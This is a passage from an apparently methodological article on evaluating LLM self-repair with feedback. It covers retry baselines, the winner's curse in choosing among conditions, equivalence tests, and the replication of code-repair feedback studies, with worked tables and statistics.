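A condition can score higher because the model had more attempts, or because the researchers tried several conditions and reported the best one, even if the content of its feedback is no better. An exact test or a paired interval won't reveal either problem, because both are calculated only from the two sets of results being compared.

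### A retry that carries no information

A model that gets feedback also gets another attempt, which helps by itself. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 50 cases, never solves another 20, and has a 30% chance on each of the other ten. One attempt per case gives 23 successes on average, or 46%. With five independent attempts, the chance of solving each uncertain case rises to 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, and the average rises to 57%. A comparison of one attempt without feedback to five attempts with it would therefore show an 11-point gain on average even if every feedback message were blank.

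*Seq@K* compares five successive attempts, in which the model sees the task, its earlier answers and some feedback on them, with the right baseline, which is five independent attempts in which it sees only the task. A task counts as solved if any attempt passes. On 30 instruction-following tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 48% at the first attempt and 78% within five independent attempts. It reached 97% within five successive attempts when it could see the grader's verdict on each requirement. Feedback seems to add about 48 points when compared with a single attempt, but it adds about 18 when compared with independent retries.

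The two arms also start from different first attempts, which adds noise. Before receiving any feedback, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 43% of the tasks in one arm and 57% of the same tasks in the other.

The coding experiments separate the effect of knowing that an answer failed from the effect of knowing why. Four models wrote programs for 45 and 40 tasks, three times per condition. The table shows the percentage solved within five attempts.

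| Tasks | Model | Independent attempts | Told only that the code failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro (45) | Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| HumanEval Pro (40) | Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
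| | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

The bare verdict changed DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores by at most 3.3 points, which is one or two tasks. Sonnet gained 17 and 26 points from it, and Gemini gained 10 and 8. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of such a difference is 7 to 8 points for single runs, and averaging three runs lowers it to 4 at best. Sonnet's gains are probably too large to be noise, while Gemini's are only suggestive.

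A bare verdict can help because the model sees its own failed code and may work out what went wrong. But seeing the old answer can also lead a model to repeat it. In the coding experiments, 48% of Qwen's revised attempts were identical to the attempt before, wasting retries that independent attempts would have used to try something new. Sonnet and Gemini never resubmitted the same code.

The last column shows much larger gains, but these messages contain up to two failed tests with their expected outputs, which are part of the answer key. The effect this can have is clearest in the 15 defective tasks that the main analysis excludes. Their tests call a function whose name the prompt never gives, so a model can only guess the name or learn it from the feedback. After its first failure on one such task, Sonnet renamed its function without changing the logic and passed. Including these tasks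 would have counted workarounds for a benchmark error as gains from the feedback.

Another experiment in *Seq@K* varied what the critic knew. Five models answered 30 questions that need specialised knowledge, and a grader marked each answer against a list of requirements. The table gives the share of initially failed requirements that the model met in its best later attempt.

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
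|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| The verdict that it had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

Critique from a model that didn't know the requirements helped no more than a fresh attempt. The interval for the bare verdict against independent attempts runs from −11.5 to +5.8 points, so a small effect in either direction is still possible. A user who knows what they want can give feedback like that in the last row, so the gain there isn't an artefact. It supports the claim that telling a model what the grader is looking for helps, which is narrower than the claim that critique helps.

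García-Carrasco and colleagues' control-software study allows a rough version of the same comparison. Across its seven models, 37 of 105 runs succeeded with no feedback, 48 with a pass/fail signal and 56 with the full report. More than half of the full report's apparent gain of 19 runs therefore also appeared with the pass/fail signal, which gave the model no information beyond whether to try again.

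Lalonde and colleagues' Java study already has such a baseline, because simple feedback adds almost nothing to the task description. Neither the test output nor the generated comment did better than simple feedback, so the study shows no sign that more information helped.

### The best of several conditions looks better than it is

If six kinds of feedback each have a true success rate of 55%, and a study tries each one on its own 50 cases, each observed rate has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/50), or 7.0 points. The largest of six independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring kind of feedback will therefore score about 64% on average, which is 9 points too high, and a paper that reports only that score will describe a gain that doesn't exist. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

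The overstatement shrinks if all six conditions use the same 50 cases. An easy set of cases raises all six scores together and so doesn't help any one of them to win. Only the noise that belongs to each condition matters. If a share s of the n cases is discordant between any two equally good conditions, their difference has variance s/n. Each condition contributes half of that, so the expected overstatement is

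κ × √(s / (2n)),

where κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. For 50 cases and a true rate of 55%, the formula gives:

| Equal conditions tried | κ | Separate cases (points too high) | Same cases, 20% discordant (points too high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 15.8 | 10.1 |

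The conditions being compared are rarely all equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for the overstatement, which is κ times the standard deviation of the measured effects times the share of their variance that is noise. If six prompts have measured scores with a standard deviation of 8 points and half of that variance is noise, the best one will look about 10 points better than the average prompt but really be about 5 points better. Choosing it is still the right decision, but the reported gain is about twice the true one.

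The same paper calculates what happens when researchers adopt a revision only if it scores higher than the current version. A revision that is truly one standard error worse will look better 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured effect will be 1.53 standard errors too high on average. If the standard error is 5 points, researchers who adopt such a revision will record an average gain of 2.6 points for a change that lowers the true score by 5 points.

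Public leaderboards have this problem on a larger scale. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries on 500 software tasks. Its two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

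Xu and colleagues' method draws a random set of tasks from the benchmark, about 268 of the 500, and ranks all the models on it. It then measures how far the winner's score on that set exceeds its score on all the tasks. After thousands of draws, it scales the average excess down to suit the full number of tasks and subtracts it from the leader's score. Each draw keeps all the models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for the models being scored on the same tasks. Xu and colleagues tested it by choosing a winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The proof behind the method assumes many tasks, so it is less trustworthy at 50, where other bootstrap methods also do badly. Their rule for sizing a benchmark is still useful. With six equally good conditions and 20% of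 cases discordant, it takes about 400 cases to keep the expected overstatement below 2 points.

Tuning prompts on the test cases has the same effect. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, showed in simulations and tuning experiments that the winner's score can be too optimistic, and that relying on it can change which system a team would choose. They distinguish between finding the prompt that did best on these cases and estimating how well a team would do on new cases if it ran the same search and used the winning prompt. A reader who wants to copy the approach needs the second. They propose splitting the evaluation cases repeatedly, using one part to choose among the candidates and the other to score the choice.

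Feedback studies do this too. When comparing gains from feedback with gains from retries across 26 model-benchmark pairings, *Seq@K* used the highest-scoring feedback setting for each pairing. It notes that these scores are optimistic because it chose the settings on the same tasks. Its test of how to choose a model is much safer because it picks the best of four models on ten tasks from one half of a benchmark and scores that model on the other half.

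Splitting a set of 50 cases in half leaves 25 held-out cases, which give a margin of error of about 18 points if 20% are discordant. It's usually better to report every condition tried, treat the winner as a candidate, and compare only that candidate with the baseline on new cases. Rerunning the winner on the old cases removes the luck from individual runs, but it doesn't help if the cases happened to suit that condition.

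### Seven prompts that don't differ significantly

Lalonde and colleagues tried seven versions of their instructions on the 50 Java programs with logical errors. The number of repairs ranged from 40 to 44 (80% to 88%), and the differences were not significant in an overall test (Q = 5.04, p = 0.54).

We can also work out from the published Q how often the versions disagreed. The numerator of Cochran's formula, computed from the seven totals, is 564, so the denominator must be about 112. The denominator is the number of discordant results across all 21 pairs of versions, so each pair disagreed on about 5.3 programs on average. With that much disagreement, chance alone would produce a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst of seven equally good versions, and the observed gap is 8. Chance probably also raised the scores of the two versions tied for first, at 88%, by a few points.

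The data therefore look just as they would if the wording made no difference. But they would look much the same if some versions were truly 5 points better than others, so they can't establish that the versions are equal. To support a claim of equality, researchers need an *equivalence test*, the comparison with a margin that Lakens describes. It tests whether the data rule out a true difference below minus the margin and, separately, whether they rule out one above plus the margin. Both tests have to be significant, and researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the data.

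Each test is one-sided at the 0.05 level, so passing both is the same as having the whole 90% interval inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end.

The totals for each version don't show how many programs had a different result from the baseline, so the intervals below assume five or six, in line with the average. They use the method that adds half a case to each outcome.

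| Version | Repairs | Difference from baseline (43) | 90% interval (points) | Inside ±10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 42 | −2 | −9.7 to +5.8 | yes |
| Add a worked example | 44 | +2 | −5.8 to +9.7 | yes |
| Omit the function description | 40 | −6 | −13.4 to +1.9 | no |
| Omit the surrounding context | 42 | −2 | −9.7 to +5.8 | yes |
| Omit the repair guidelines | 41 | −4 | −12.2 to +4.5 | no |
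| Omit the assistant's role | 44 | +2 | −5.8 to +9.7 | yes |

Four of the six versions count as equivalent to the baseline with a margin of 10 points, but none does with a margin of 5. Those four passes are fragile. If the step-by-step version had seven discordant programs instead of five, its interval would start at −10.9 and it would fail. A margin of 10 points is generous, because it treats a version that fails five more programs in 50 as no worse. Showing equivalence within 5 points with 80% power would take about 365 programs, if the versions really are equal and their results differ as often as these did.

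Researchers who only want to know whether a cheaper prompt is good enough can run only one of the two tests, which is called a *non-inferiority test*. On the same assumption about discordant programs, it shows that removing the assistant's role from the prompt lowers the score by at most about 6 points. A team that pays for every word of the prompt may find that loss acceptable.

### Which result came back in a second study?

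Dai and colleagues reported in April 2025 that test output was the most useful kind of feedback for all five models they tried on 394 Python tasks. Lalonde and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of those models, then switched to Java. The table compares simple feedback with test output and with the generated "human" comment, in percentage points.

| Data | Model | Test minus simple | Simple minus "human" |
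|---|---|---|---|
| Python, original | GPT-4o | +3.5 | +8.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.6 | +7.6 |
| | Gemini 1.5 | +6.0 | +2.8 |
| | GLM-4 | +4.1 | +6.9 |
| | Qwen2.5 | +5.7 | +6.4 |
| Python, repeated | GPT-4o | +2.9 | +7.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.1 | +6.5 |
| Java, logical errors | GPT-4o-mini | −4 | +12 |
| Java, compilation errors | GPT-4o-mini | no test feedback | +14 |

Test output led again for both models in the repeated Python experiment. Because that experiment reused the original faulty programs and feedback messages, the repeat can show whether the result holds up in new runs, but not whether it would hold for other programs. The lead is also small for any single model. If a fifth of the tasks were discordant, GPT-4o's 2.9-point lead would be 1.3 standard errors from zero.

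In the repeated experiment with GPT-4o, test output's lead came entirely from one of the two sources of tasks. On the 230 tasks from real software projects, test output led 42.1% to 35.7%. On the 164 short programming puzzles, simple feedback led 79.3% to 78.7%. Test output may help mainly where models often fail without it. That would fit the Java result, where simple feedback alone repaired 86%, but nobody has tested this directly.

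Simple feedback beat test output in Java, but this is weak evidence that the two languages differ. Java's estimate is about 7 points below GPT-4o's in the repeated Python experiment. Under the same assumption about discordant Python tasks, that gap has a standard error of about 4 points and a p-value of about 0.09. The two experiments also used different models and different ways of creating errors.

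"Test feedback" also meant different kinds of messages in Python and Java. In Python it was the output of pytest, which often explains a failure in detail. In Java it came from JUnit, after GPT-4o-mini had converted simple pass/fail scripts into formal tests. Lalonde and colleagues note that JUnit gives little guidance when nobody has written custom messages for it. A study that finds no benefit from terse test feedback therefore doesn't contradict one that found a benefit from detailed test feedback.

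The last column of the table is more consistent. Simple feedback beat the generated "human" comment in all nine rows, by 3 to 14 points. The rows aren't independent, because the seven Python rows share 394 tasks and both Java rows start from the same 50. Still, other data support this comparison best, although it was not significant on logical errors after Holm's correction (adjusted p = 0.094).

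Even that finding depends on how the comments were written. In the first version of the benchmark, the prompt limited comments to three sentences and forbade actual code. The current version adds tasks from SWE-bench Verified and new kinds of feedback. In its experiments with several rounds of repair, mixed feedback and "LLM-Expert" feedback produce the largest gains. Anyone who cites FeedbackEval for the claim that test output works best should therefore say which version they mean.

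A gain can also be smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate desktop programs by clicking and typing. When a response broke the format rules, one version of the software sent the request again, allowing up to three attempts. The other also showed the model its rejected response with an error message, so the comparison isolated the effect of this feedback. When Qwen3.8 Flash Next could see one screenshot, it scored 76.2 on 55 tasks without the feedback and 77.7 with it. But the 76.2 is the average of three evaluations, which ranged from 70.5 to 83.0, so the 1.5-point gain is very weak evidence that the feedback helped.

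With five and ten screenshots, the gains were 2.6 and 4.4 points, and in both settings the score with feedback was higher than in any of the three evaluations without it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that feedback helps most when the model can see more of its recent work. The evidence is thin, since they ran the feedback version only once per setting. If feedback made no difference, one evaluation with it would beat all three without it a quarter of the time, and this would happen in at least two of the three settings about 16% of the time.

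### Reporting the fifty Java repairs

A full report of the logical errors needs two small tables. The first gives each condition's result, calculated over all 50 programs with one run per program.

| Feedback | Repaired | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |
| Test output | 41 of 50 | 82% | 69% to 90% |
| "Human" (generated) | 37 of 50 | 74% | 60% to 84% |

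The second gives the paired comparisons, with the counts from which a reader can recompute everything else.

| Comparison | Both repaired | Only first | Only second | Neither | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Exact p | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vs "human" | 37 | 6 | 0 | 7 | +12 | 2 to 21 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Test vs "human" | 36 | 5 | 1 | 8 | +8 | −2 to 17 | 0.219 | 0.44 |
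| Simple vs test | 41 | 2 | 0 | 7 | +4 | −3 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The text beside the tables could read:

GPT-4o-mini tried once to repair each of 50 Java programs under each of three kinds of feedback. It repaired 43 programs after a bare statement that the code was wrong, 41 after seeing the output of the failing tests, and 37 after a debugging comment it had generated. The bare statement succeeded on six programs where the generated comment failed, and the reverse never happened (12 points, 95% interval 2 to 21, p = 0.094 after correction for three comparisons). Test output did no better than the bare statement, and the interval for that difference allows it an advantage of at most about 3 points. Each condition ran once, so we can't say how much these counts would change on a second run. GPT-4o-mini also introduced the errors, which may have made them easier for it to repair. The results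 apply to this model, to errors of this kind, and to test output in this format.

Some claims that a reader might want to draw from the study go further than the data:

| Claim | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| Generated comments work worse than a bare message for this model | Suggested by the 6–0 split, and supported by the compilation errors and the Python experiments |
| Simple feedback is the best of the three | Not shown. Its lead over test output is two programs, and the top score of three tends to be too high |
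| Simple feedback and test output are equally good | Only within 10 points, and nobody set that margin in advance |
| Test output doesn't help models repair Java code | No. The study covers one model, with terse test messages and few failures left to repair |
| Feedback from human experts is worse than no information | No. No human wrote any of the comments |
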